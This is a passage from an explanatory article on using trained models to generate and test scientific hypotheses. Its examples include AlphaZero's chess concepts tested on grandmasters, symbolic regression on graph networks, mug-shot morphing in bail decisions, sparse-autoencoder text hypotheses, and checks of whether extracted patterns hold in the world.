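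Students that learned from a concept's prototypes improved much more than those that learned from random positions in AlphaZero's games. They also improved more when tested on random positions, so the prototypes may be better training material in general, not only examples of one concept.

**Is the concept new?** The researchers fed 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games and the same number from AlphaZero's games through the network. From each set they computed basis vectors, the main directions in which its activations vary. The novelty score compares how well the two sets of directions can reconstruct $v$:

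$$\min_\beta \Big\|v - \sum_{i=1}^k \beta_i u_i^{\text{human}}\Big\|^2 - \min_\gamma \Big\|v - \sum_{i=1}^k \gamma_i u_i^{\text{AlphaZero}}\Big\|^2 .$$

If $v$ = (0.6, 0.8), the only human direction is (1, 0) and the only AlphaZero direction is (0, 1), then the human direction leaves an error of 0.8² = 0.64 and the AlphaZero direction leaves 0.6² = 0.36. The score is the difference, 0.28, so AlphaZero's games describe the concept better. Schut and colleagues kept a vector only if its score was positive for every number of directions $k$ they tried. This removed another 27.1%, so about 18 of every 1,000 original candidates passed both filters.

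The score measures how novel an idea is in play, not whether grandmasters already know it. They might understand an idea but rarely use it, perhaps because it is too risky against a human opponent.

### Testing the concepts on four grandmasters

All four participants held or had held world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, and no two had the same set. They first attempted four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and finally attempted new puzzles from the same concepts. The researchers never told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

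| Grandmaster | Before study | After study | Change, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| Together | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The paper gives the fourth grandmaster's gain as 6 points, which would be correct for a score of 7 out of 16. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

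Schut and colleagues describe a puzzle for one of the concepts. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move beside Black's king, and only then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. Several moves later, White gives up the queen, conventionally worth 9 points, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together. White is better afterwards because Black's pawn has moved, and would be lost if it were still on its old square. Provoking a weakness is a familiar idea, but doing so to prepare a long-term queen sacrifice is not. On this concept, the grandmaster's score rose from zero out of four puzzles to two out of four.

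The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error across concepts of at least about 0.32. The average gain is therefore at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, not 7. It is probably not pure luck, but the result for any one grandmaster or concept means little. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

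The bigger weakness is the lack of a control group. Every grandmaster studied AlphaZero's lines for the selected concepts, so we can't tell how much they would have improved after studying something else. They may have become used to the format, or learned to distrust the natural move whenever they saw a puzzle. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this kind of priming, but argue that top players should be less prone to it because they already look for unusual ideas. The puzzles after study might also have been easier, although puzzles were randomly assigned to come before or after it.

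Some of the student networks learned from random positions as a control, but the grandmasters had no such control group. A similar experiment with people would give half of the players AlphaZero's lines for random positions of equal difficulty. It would also swap the two sets of puzzles for half of the players in each group. Few grandmasters are this strong, so the experiment might need slightly weaker players, who would be easier to recruit but might learn things that stronger players already know.

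### Why human improvement is a strong test

Asking experts whether an explanation makes sense mostly measures its plausibility. The grandmasters called AlphaZero's ideas "clever" and "very nice", but they could have praised the ideas without being able to use them. To solve an unseen puzzle, a player must recognise when an idea applies and work out the moves without the model's help. A vague or misleading explanation is unlikely to give them that ability.

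Testing top experts also gives some evidence of whether an idea is new, because a beginner could improve just by learning what any textbook contains. When a world champion improves, the idea is more likely to be new to human chess, or at least one that the best players fail to apply.

The logistic regression on fragment lengths was a similar test, but it used the insight in a simple model instead of teaching it to grandmasters. The regression could succeed only if the insight was useful without the network. Fitting a regression costs less than a study with grandmasters and avoids the problem of fatigue. However, a regression needs the insight expressed as measurements that someone has already defined, while people can learn an idea from examples even if nobody has put it into words.

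People who improve after studying a model's concepts have learned something useful from it, but what they learned may be a shortcut. If radiologists learned the pneumonia network's hospital cues, their diagnoses would improve only at the hospitals in its training data. A medical version of the chess study would therefore have to test doctors on patients from other hospitals and compare their answers with diagnoses that don't come from the model. Even in chess, agreement with AlphaZero is an imperfect measure, because a different move may be just as good. Researchers could use an independent chess program to measure how much each answer improves the player's position.

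A failed test is harder to interpret. Two of the thirteen concepts had lower scores after study, which could mean that the vectors represented nothing coherent, that four examples were too few, or that the later puzzles were harder. Schut and colleagues suggest giving players more time and letting them try their own moves against AlphaZero, so they can find out why it did not choose those moves.

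The grandmasters also learned the concepts even though no one could say exactly what they were. To describe the concept involving the queen sacrifice, Schut and colleagues compared its vector with those of known concepts and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces, but they warn that this description may not fully capture it. A player can still use a concept described this loosely, but scientists who want others to test a hypothesis have to state it, most precisely as an equation.

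## Deriving equations and visible differences from a model

In physics, a hypothesis usually takes the form of an equation, which a program can search for. In economics or medicine, it may be a claim about a visible difference, such as that judges release well-groomed defendants more often. To help people find such a difference, a generative model can alter an image until the trained model's prediction changes, and people can then name what changed in the image.

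### Searching for a formula

Symbolic regression is a search over formulas. A program combines variables, constants and operations at random, mutates the results, and keeps the formulas that fit the data well for their length. A long enough formula can fit almost anything, so the program returns the best formula it found at each level of complexity, and a rule picks one of them. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, choose the formula with the highest value of

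$$-\frac{\Delta \log(\text{error})}{\Delta\,\text{complexity}},$$

which is the proportional drop in error for each unit of added complexity. Every variable, constant and simple operation counts as one unit, and operations such as logarithms count as three.

The table shows part of one search. The data came from a simulation in which particles attract each other with a force proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is the distance between them. The other particle has mass $m_2$ and lies $\Delta x$ to the side and $\Delta y$ above.

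| Formula | Complexity | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-34.8\,\Delta x/r^2$ | 8 | 31.17 | 0.39 |
| $-15.6\,m_2\Delta x/r^2$ | 10 | 7.93 | 0.68 |
| $(\Delta y - 15.6\,m_2\Delta x)/r^2$ | 12 | 6.96 | 0.07 |
| $(10.7\,\Delta y - 15.5\,m_2\Delta x)/r^2$ | 14 | 2.48 | 0.52 |
| $(4.59\,m_2\Delta y - 15.5\,m_2\Delta x)/r^2$ | 16 | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| $(4.55\,m_2\Delta y - 15.5\,m_2\Delta x)/r^2 - 0.238$ | 18 | 0.42 | 0.05 |

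The fifth formula is the best choice, and it has the right form. The force has strength $m_2/r$ and points along $(\Delta x, \Delta y)/r$, so each of its components contains $m_2$ and $1/r^2$. The sixth formula is slightly more accurate, but not by enough to justify the two units of complexity added by its extra constant.

The rule can also select a formula that is too simple. In a simulation with a 1/*r*² force, it ranks a formula that leaves out $\Delta x$ slightly above a longer one with about a ninth of the error. The shorter formula still shows correctly how the force depends on mass and distance.

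### Why the network's structure matters

The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with the number of variables. When Cranmer and colleagues ran the search on raw data from six particles, it returned a formula that fitted poorly. The formula also made no sense, because it was supposed to give the second particle's acceleration but didn't contain that particle's position.

They got much better results by first training a graph network, which computes accelerations in three steps:

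1. For every pair of particles, a small network turns their properties and positions into a "message", which is a list of numbers.
2. The messages that reach each particle are added up.
3. A second small network turns this total and the particle's own properties into its acceleration.

Newtonian mechanics has the same structure, with forces in place of messages. The researchers could therefore fit one formula to the first small network and another to the second. If each formula had a billion candidates, searching for both at once would cover a billion billion pairs, while searching separately would cover two billion formulas.

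Training does not require the messages to be forces, but Cranmer and colleagues argue that they must be closely related to forces if they have few enough components. If the network predicts accelerations perfectly for any number of particles, the second small network must give the same result whether it receives the sum of two messages or handles each message separately and adds the results. The second network must therefore be linear. If messages have as many components as forces, each message must then be a force that the network has rotated or stretched. With 100 components, the network can encode the forces in other ways.

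They tested this on eight simulations of springs, electric charges and the two attractive forces above, each in two and three dimensions. The table shows the share of the variation in the strongest message components that the true forces explained (R², where 1 means all of it) and how often the search recovered the right law.

| Messages | R² | Laws recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 100 components | 0.00–0.04 | 0 of 8 |
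| 100 components, with a penalty on large messages | 0.98–1.00, but below 0.01 for charges | 6 of 8 |
| 2 or 3 components, to match the dimensions of space | 0.95–1.00 | 8 of 8 |

The three types of network predicted about equally well, so their accuracy did not show which ones contained a readable law. The most reliable type also needed the most prior knowledge, because the researchers had to set the number of components in advance. All the recovered laws were rediscoveries, because the researchers had built them into the simulations.

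### A new formula for dark matter

Cranmer and colleagues then tried a problem without a known answer. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and they wanted to predict how much denser than average the matter around a halo is. Their data were 215,854 halos from one simulation of the universe. They trained a graph network with the penalty on messages, and only one of its 100 message components ended up carrying information. Symbolic regression then gave this formula for the excess density $\delta_i$ at halo $i$:

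$$\delta_i = C_1 + \frac{e_i}{C_2 + C_3 M_i}, \qquad e_i = \sum_{j\neq i}\frac{C_4 + M_j}{C_5 + (C_6\, r_{ij})^{C_7}}$$

Here $M_i$ is the halo's mass, $r_{ij}$ is its distance to halo $j$, and the $C$s are constants that the researchers refitted to the data. The formula's average error was 0.088, which is 27% lower than the 0.121 of a hand-made formula that adds up the masses of all halos within 20 distance units.

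The sum $e_i$ in the new formula is close to the hand-made sum, but its radius is fitted to the data. The fitted value of $C_7$ is about 20, so a neighbour's influence is almost constant up to a certain distance and then drops steeply. If a halo at that distance has a weight of 50%, one 10% closer has 89% and one 10% further away has 13%. The hand-made formula's radius was fixed at 20, so part of the improvement may come from a better radius, which a researcher could have found without a network.

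With the fitted constants, a heavier halo also strengthens the effect of its neighbours in the hand-made formula but weakens it in the new one. Cranmer and colleagues found some of the differences between the formulas unclear and left a detailed interpretation to later work. They also found a formula that replaces the halos' masses with their speeds, which astronomers can observe more directly. Its error was 0.120, about the same as the hand-made formula's.

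To see whether a formula extrapolates better than a network, they removed the densest 20% of halos from the training data and repeated the whole procedure. The search found a formula of the same form.

| | Error on halos like those in training | Error on the densest halos |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula extracted from it | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The network was more accurate than the formula on familiar halos, but its error more than doubled on unfamiliar ones, while the formula's error barely changed. This is good evidence that the formula captures a regularity in the simulation. The evidence comes from a single simulation, though, so it doesn't show that the formula holds for the real universe.

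Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas*, filmed charged dust particles in a laboratory plasma. They trained a model on these measurements, with a structure that separates the forces between particles from other influences. The learned forces explained more than 99% of the variation in the particles' accelerations. Two independent ways of inferring each particle's mass from the model agreed, which is a check that the forces were real. Physicists already knew that the forces between particles in a plasma don't have to be equal and opposite. The new finding was that the particles' charges, and the distance over which the plasma screens them, differed considerably from common theoretical assumptions.

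Graph networks suit problems in which many similar objects interact. Another option is a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which builds its output from learned functions of a single variable. Halverson explains that researchers can plot these functions and often replace each with a standard one, such as a square or a sine. The small network that predicted knot signatures was a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, and the formula researchers derived from it was already known.

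Extraction can only recover what the model has learned. In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) cite models that predicted planetary orbits accurately without learning Newtonian mechanics. The force law extracted from such a model can be meaningless.

### Morphing a mug shot

There is no obvious equation to look for in a photograph of a face. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) studied how judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, decide whether to jail a defendant before trial. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or commit another crime. The judges detained 23% of defendants.

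A network that received only the mug shot predicted these detention decisions with an AUROC of 0.625, compared with 0.780 for a model that also used the charge, criminal record, age and gender. Judges detained the quarter of defendants with the highest predicted probability of detention from the mug shot 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. Detention rates for people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes differed by only 4.8 points. The network predicted judges' behaviour, not defendants', so its accuracy does not mean that faces reveal criminality.

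Ludwig and Mullainathan first checked whether the network had only learned what psychologists already knew. Gender, age, race, skin tone, four traits from earlier research (such as how trustworthy a face looks) and people's guesses about the judges' decisions together explained 22.3% of the variation in the network's predictions. When they controlled for all these factors, the link between the predictions and the actual decisions weakened only slightly, from 0.70 to 0.62 points of detention rate per point of prediction, which suggests that the unexplained variation was not just noise. People who guessed which of two similar defendants a judge had detained were right only 51.4% of the time.

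Heatmaps revealed little about what else the network used. A test heatmap for a network that predicts age highlighted almost the whole face.

They therefore altered the faces. To keep them looking like faces, they trained a generative adversarial network, which consists of a generator that draws faces and a second network that tries to distinguish them from real mug shots. After training, the generator $G$ turns a list of numbers $z$ into a realistic face, and similar lists give similar faces. If $m$ is the predicted chance of detention, a morph repeats small steps of the form

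$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\,\nabla_z\, m\big(G(z)\big),$$

where $\eta$ sets the step size. Each step changes the face in the direction that raises the prediction fastest, and the generator keeps the result realistic. Subtracting instead of adding lowers the prediction. The resulting pair of faces is a kind of counterfactual, like the pictures that experts judged in order to correct a classifier, but here the aim is to learn what the pair reveals.

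### Naming what changed

Researchers might see whatever they expect in such pairs, so Ludwig and Mullainathan asked paid participants with no stake in the result to guess which face in each pair had the higher predicted risk. With feedback, their accuracy rose from slightly above chance to nearly 70%. When the participants then described the difference in words, more than 30% named some version of "well groomed", according to Bocconi University.

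A separate group rated real mug shots for grooming, and the ratings correlated with the network's predictions. The researchers then made new morphs that kept grooming constant, and participants consistently named a second feature, a heavier or rounder face.

| Feature | Gap in detention rate between top and bottom quarters | Who was detained less often |
|---|---|---|
| Well groomed | 5.5 points | Better-groomed defendants |
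| Heavy-faced | 7 points | Defendants with heavier faces |
| All information in the mug shot | 20.4 points | Defendants with low predictions |

The two features explained a far larger share of the network's predictions than all the other known variables except gender. A comparison with the last row suggests that much of the signal has still not been identified. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not recognised either feature as an influence on judges, which is better evidence of novelty than a literature search alone.

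Ludwig and Mullainathan also set aside 19,009 cases that they did not use until the journal had accepted the paper. When they repeated the analysis on these cases, the main findings were similar. Setting cases aside protects against the common problem of researchers trying many analyses and unintentionally fitting the data they use for checking. But all the cases came from one county, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

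The correlations also do not prove that grooming influences judges. Judges hear things in court that are missing from the data, and well-groomed defendants might differ in those too. In a laboratory experiment, the researchers randomly varied how groomed or heavy-faced a defendant looked and asked participants to decide as if they were judges. Participants were more likely to detain the less groomed and less heavy-faced versions. This shows that appearance affected the participants' decisions, and makes an effect on real judges more plausible.

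If judges do react to these features, they could still be using them as a sign of real risk. Ludwig and Mullainathan estimated that rearrest risk would then have to rise by 1.14 points for each point of the mug-shot prediction, but they measured a rise of 0.61. They tentatively conclude that the judges are making an error, which would mean the network has revealed a shortcut in human judgement. The estimate is uncertain because nobody can observe whether detained defendants would have committed crimes, and because police decisions affect who gets rearrested.

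### Medical images and an expert panel

Crowd workers can recognise a tidy haircut, but interpreting medical images requires specialists. Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, studied eight prediction tasks on photographs of the retina and the outside of the eye, and on chest X-rays. For each task, they used a classifier to guide the training of an image generator and identified the attributes that most affected the classifier's output. Unlike the mug-shot morphs, their pictures change one attribute at a time, so a viewer doesn't have to separate several changes.

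An interdisciplinary panel then discussed what each attribute might mean. The panel considered social explanations as well as biological ones, because a doctor who looks only for disease may miss a difference in how people live or how a clinic takes its pictures. The attributes fell into three groups:

| Interpretation | Examples |
|---|---|
| Known medical signs | Types of cataract, an enlarged heart |
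| Confounders | Underexposed X-rays raised the prediction of an abnormality, and eye make-up raised the prediction of low haemoglobin |
| Possibly new | Differences in the retina between people who report being male and female |

Eye make-up probably predicts low haemoglobin because women have lower levels on average and wear make-up more often. Someone who knew only the classifier's accuracy might have concluded that it had found a sign of anaemia in the eye. But the panel's judgements are also hypotheses, and Lang and colleagues present them as a starting point for further research. An attribute that looks biologically plausible could still come from an unfamiliar confounder.

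### Hypotheses about text

A language model can name differences between texts in the way that people name differences between faces. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, introduce a method called HypotheSAEs, which looks for features of a text that predict some outcome, such as how many readers click on a headline:

1. Convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and train a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings.
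2. Use a regression that sets most weights to zero to select the features that best predict the outcome.
3. Show a language model texts that activate a selected feature strongly and weakly, and ask what distinguishes them. Repeat this three times and keep the description that best identifies strongly activating texts.

The result is a description such as "asks a question directly to the reader". A language model then marks which held-out texts fit the description, and a regression tests whether those marks predict the outcome. The test doesn't use the autoencoder, so a wrong description can't pass just because the feature it misdescribes predicts the outcome.

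Movva and colleagues generated 20 hypotheses for each of three datasets and compared the method with three alternatives. The table shows how many hypotheses were significant on held-out texts after correcting for testing 20 at once.

| Method | Headlines (clicks) | Restaurant reviews (rating) | US Congress speeches (party) | Total of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| Neural network with features that a language model names | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 |
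| Clustering texts by topic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 |
| Asking a language model directly | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 |

Three quarters of the hypotheses were significant, almost twice as many as with the next best method. The share depends on the number generated. When the researchers generated 100 hypotheses for the speeches, 33 were significant.

Many of the confirmed hypotheses are obvious, such as that complaints about rude staff go with low restaurant ratings. The findings about headlines are more interesting. Mentions of surprise or shock went with more clicks, while questions to the reader and stories about helping a community went with fewer. All 15 significant hypotheses still predicted clicks after the researchers controlled for five hypotheses from an earlier study of the same headlines. For the speeches, 28 of the 33 added information beyond a list of 300 phrases that economists had already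 linked to one party or the other.

A hypothesis can also pass a test on held-out data because of a confounder. For example, the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" strongly predicted a Republican speaker. The speeches come from 2005 to 2007, when Republicans controlled both chambers and so handled much of the routine procedure. The pattern would probably weaken or reverse under a Democratic majority. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the method so that researchers can account for such background variables when selecting features, but they still have to think of the variables themselves.

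Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are more useful for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. That would explain why these autoencoders can be disappointing for controlling models but still produce good hypotheses.

### How accurate a name has to be

Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much a hypothesis can lose when someone puts it into words. Let $S$ be the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without a feature, for an outcome between 0 and 1. If $Z$ is the autoencoder feature and $\hat Z$ is its description, then

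$$S(\hat Z) \ge S(Z) - \frac{1 - \min(\text{precision}, \text{recall})}{\min(\Pr[Z=0],\, \Pr[\hat Z=0])} .$$

Precision is the share of texts matching the description that activate the feature, and recall is the share of texts activating the feature that match the description. Suppose that 10% of texts activate the feature, 10% match the description, and the feature changes the average outcome by 0.30. If precision and recall are both 0.9, the description's effect can be smaller than the feature's by at most 0.1/0.9 = 0.11, so it must be at least 0.19. If both are 0.7, the possible difference is 0.33, which exceeds the feature's whole effect, so the theorem guarantees nothing. For headlines, the significant descriptions changed the outcome by between 0.09 and 0.26, so the theorem would give a useful guarantee only for very accurate descriptions.

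Names are often less accurate than that. In a test on Wikipedia articles with five known categories, the method described two of them correctly. The other three descriptions were too narrow or too broad. For example, it described a category of roads throughout the north-eastern United States as "a New York State Route".

People who name the feature a morph changes can make the same mistake, and a correlation won't always reveal it. If the morphs had changed hair length and participants had called this grooming, ratings of grooming on real photographs might still have correlated with the network's predictions, because hair length and grooming often go together. A stricter check would be to change only the named feature in a set of faces and measure how much the network's prediction shifts.

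### Choosing a route

| Route | What it needs | Main ways it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic regression | A network whose parts match the structure of the problem and have few inputs | The formula fits by chance, or only within the range of the data |
| Morphing | A good image generator and people who can recognise the changes | People misname the change, or the generator can't draw it |
| Sparse features of text | Thousands of texts with known outcomes and a capable language model | The description is too broad or too narrow, or reflects a confounder |

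Even a short formula can match the data by chance if the search is large enough. With ten yes-or-no observations, an unrelated formula has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching them all, so a search through 100,000 such formulas would find about 98 perfect matches. Cranmer and colleagues fitted their force laws to 5,000 examples each, which makes a chance match very unlikely, but a smaller experiment would be at risk of one.

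The other two routes also search through many candidates. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) therefore argues that researchers who generate many hypotheses should also test many, using statistics designed for that purpose. If they report only the best few, readers can't judge how many would have looked good by luck.

Cost is becoming less of an obstacle. On the speeches, HypotheSAEs took 18 minutes and cost $1.29, while the most expensive alternative took 15 hours and cost $70. Mug shots took more work because they required hundreds of thousands of human ratings, which a regression can't replace, and because people can only name what they have words for. Ludwig and Mullainathan accept that their procedure can't produce a wholly new concept the way physicists did with gravity.

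## Testing whether a hypothesis from a model holds in the world

A formula or named feature extracted from a model describes the model but might not describe the world, because a model can predict well without containing the mechanism that produced its data. For instance, a model could predict the time of tomorrow's sunrise from the last few sunrise times without representing the Earth's rotation.

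Posner and colleagues argue that this limits what anyone can learn by interpreting a trained model. Ordinary training rewards accurate predictions but doesn't make a model organise what it learns into mechanisms, by which they mean reusable rules for how a set of things changes. They conclude that researchers must encourage such structure during training, as Cranmer and colleagues did when they built a graph network around forces between pairs of particles.

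Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, see more value in finished models. In their view, a mechanism found in a model can suggest precise hypotheses, but independent evidence, such as an experiment or a new dataset, has to settle whether those hypotheses are true of the world. The knot theorem fits this view because its proof doesn't depend on what the network computed.

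Both positions can be right. The practical questions are how often a model's mechanism turns out to be real and how much work it takes to check. A computer can test a conjecture on millions of knots, but a biologist may need months for a single experiment, so a low success rate is a much bigger problem in biology. Two negative results, one from physics and one from genetics, suggest the rate can be low even when the model is accurate.

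### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on simulated orbits. Each of its 10 million training sequences lists the positions of the planets in one imaginary solar system at regular intervals, and the model learned to predict the next position. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems it had not seen.

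Under Newton's law of gravitation, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to $m_1 m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses and $r$ is the distance between them. A model that had learned this law should need only a few examples to predict forces. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 1% of the true force vectors in our solar system, but it predicted the rest poorly.

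They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and ran symbolic regression on its predictions for five different samples of solar systems. The search returned a different formula each time:

| Sample | Force proportional to |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\big(\sin(1/\sin(r-0.24)) + 1.45\big)\,/\,(1/r + m_2)$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
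| 4 | $\sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. As a control, Vafa and colleagues trained another model that received the true masses, relative positions and velocities. It predicted the forces well, and symbolic regression on its output recovered Newton's law for every sample, so the procedure could find the law when the model's output followed it.

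The experiment shows that the model had no single force law to extract. The five formulas are probably not laws that the model follows. Symbolic regression always returns its best candidate, even when the predictions are too irregular for a short formula to fit.

A broader test led to the same conclusion. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 100 small invented tasks in which the correct output was a simple function of the masses, positions and velocities. The model often gave similar outputs for orbits in very different states and different outputs for orbits in similar states.

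Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest that such models instead learn what they need for their original task. They took a model trained to predict moves and fine-tuned it to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board was often wrong, but it frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues traced part of the orbit model's failure to its input format in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026). Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own random code, so neighbouring bins started out unrelated. Even after training, a linear readout of position from these codes had an R² of only about 0.86. Without accurate positions, a model can't compute the distance that Newton's law requires.

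Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead. They also added noise to the past positions during training, which taught the model to recover from its own small errors. With these changes, what the model learned depended on how many past positions it was given. The table shows how well linear probes recovered the force and the shape of the elliptical orbit from the model's activations.

| Past positions visible | Force, R² | Ellipse, R² | Prediction error |
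|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 | Higher |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 | Lower |

The reason is that, for a short time step $\Delta t$,

$$\text{next} \approx 2 \times \text{current} - \text{previous} + \text{acceleration} \times \Delta t^2 .$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. A model given only two positions must get the rest from the acceleration, which is proportional to the force, but a model given a hundred can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

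This supports Posner and colleagues, because a design choice made before training determined whether there was a precise force to find. A developer who chose the model with the lowest prediction error would have picked the one with the ellipse. But Liu and colleagues knew that two positions were enough because they already knew the form of Newton's equations, and nobody has that knowledge about an unsolved problem.

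A scientist who extracted the ellipse from the model would have learned something true. Kepler described elliptical orbits decades before Newton explained them. But knowing that orbits are elliptical wouldn't help the scientist predict the path of a falling apple.

### Gene networks read from attention

Single-cell foundation models learn from measurements of how active each gene is in millions of individual cells. Biologists want to use them to find out which genes regulate which. A common approach is to treat a high attention weight between two genes as a regulatory link.

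*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested this approach in 37 analyses of two models, Geneformer and scGPT. The main data came from experiments in which biologists turned down one gene at a time and recorded which other genes changed. For each of 280 genes that were turned down, Kendiukhov ranked about 2,000 others by how strongly they were linked to it, and measured how well the ranking picked out those that changed.

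| Ranking based on | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Geneformer's attention weights | 0.704 |
| Correlation between the two genes' activity | 0.703 |
| One simple property of each gene, such as how much its activity varies | 0.81–0.88 |
| Three simple properties combined | 0.895 |
| The same three properties and attention | 0.895 |

Attention did no better than a correlation computed from a single dataset. The simple properties did much better, even though they contain no information about regulation, since they rank the genes in the same order whichever gene the biologists turned down. They probably do well partly because a change is easier to detect in a gene that is active and variable. Without this comparison, attention's score of 0.70 could have been mistaken for moderate evidence that attention reveals regulation.

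In a second cell type, attention scored 0.75 and correlation 0.66. But even there, the simple properties alone scored 0.942, and adding attention raised this by only 0.0001.

Kendiukhov also tried removing the parts of Geneformer that seemed to encode regulation. The model computes its attention weights in 324 units called heads. Kendiukhov ranked the heads by how well their weights matched a database of known regulatory links, then switched off the top 50. The AUROC fell from 0.704 to 0.701, a drop that could be due to chance. Switching off 20 random heads lowered the AUROC to 0.697, a small but statistically significant drop.

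This is weaker evidence than the comparison with simple properties. The score of 0.704 comes from attention in layer 13 of 18. If Kendiukhov also used layer 13 to measure the effect of switching off heads, then switching off heads in later layers could not have changed the score, even though the known regulatory links were easiest to recover from late layers. That would explain why switching off every head in layer 14 left the score exactly the same.

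The study also lacks a positive control. No existing method reliably recovers causal links across the whole genome, so we can't be sure that these tests would detect them. Attention in the early layers does reflect known contacts between proteins. Kendiukhov's conclusion covers only attention weights and the other components tested, so the model may still represent regulation elsewhere.

### Equally accurate models with different explanations

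A model can contain a real pattern that another, equally accurate model lacks. Suppose that genes A and B always have equal activity. The scores 2A, 2B and A + B then give every patient the same prediction, but a faithful explanation would show that the first depends on A, the second on B and the third on both. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* therefore describes even a perfectly faithful explanation as an account of one arbitrary model among many good ones.

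Bensmail (2025), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, trained 10,000 logistic regressions to distinguish tumours from normal tissue, one for each combination of 100 strengths of the penalty on large weights and 100 splits of the data. Models with strong and weak penalties differed in mean accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points, yet they ranked different genes highest. HMGCS2 was among the top 50 genes in 73 of the 100 splits with strong penalties and in none with weak ones. For CCK, the counts were 2 and 87.

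Researchers often average the explanations of many models to get a more stable list. Bensmail simulated 50 researchers who each averaged models across a conventional range of penalties, and HMGCS2 appeared on none of their lists. For 43 of them, the averaged list mixed genes favoured by strong penalties with genes favoured by weak ones more fully than any single model they had trained, so it described a combination that none of those models used.

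Bensmail also reconstructed a published workflow for finding biomarkers and refitted it on 20 resamples of its patients. The refit closest to the averaged list of 50 genes shared 23 of them, and no gene on that list appeared in all 20 refits.

A hypothesis drawn from a model should still appear when the model is retrained. Changing only the random seed is not a sufficient test, so researchers should also vary the sample of data, the training settings and the type of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) links differences in attribution to whether a model is linear or built from decision trees, even among models whose predictions agree.

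A hypothesis can fail this test and still be true. If A and B carry the same information, A may still be the cause, and an experiment that changes A alone could show this. The models may also agree at a coarser level. Hu and colleagues cite a study in which individual sparse autoencoder features changed between training runs, but the subspaces they occupied were reproducible.

Passing the test doesn't confirm a hypothesis either, because retrained models share the same data. If we retrained the horse classifier a hundred times, it would probably learn the copyright tag every time.

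### Six tests in order of strength

The tests below run roughly from weakest to strongest, and the later ones usually cost more.

| Test | What it can rule out | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the analysis on retrained models | An accident of one training run | A confounder in the shared data |
| Compare with a simple baseline | A pattern that simpler statistics explain | A confounder missing from the baseline |
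| Hold suspected confounders constant | The confounders that someone thought of | All the others |
| Use a negative control, such as another disease | A signal that also appears where the hypothesis says it shouldn't | An artefact found only in the cases of interest |
| Test on an independent cohort | Peculiarities of one collection | An artefact common to both collections |
| Intervene in the world | A correlation without a causal effect | An effect that depends on the conditions of the experiment |

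Changing a model's input is an intervention on the model rather than on the world. Biologists learned what the yeast model computes by inserting motifs into its input, but they had to edit living yeast to learn what a cell does. How far down the table a hypothesis must be tested depends on its use. A blood marker can help with diagnosis without causing the disease, but a drug target must have a causal effect.

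The fragment-length signal for Alzheimer's disease has only partly passed these tests so far. Goodfire reports results for one trained model, so we don't know whether a retrained model would also rely on length. Results from the baseline comparison, the Parkinson's control and the independent cohort were encouraging but inconclusive.

Confounders are the most pressing concern because how blood is handled affects fragment length. *Long-read sequencing identifies aberrant fragmentation patterns linked to elevated cell-free DNA levels* (Berman, Erdman and colleagues, 2026) examined blood from cancer patients at several hospitals. More than 40% of the samples left at room temperature for 6 to 24 hours contained an excess of long fragments, which blood cells had released in the tube. *Evaluation of pre-analytical factors affecting plasma DNA analysis* found that fragment size also varies with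 the extraction kit. Goodfire ranks regions within each person, but this removes only changes that leave the regions in the same order.

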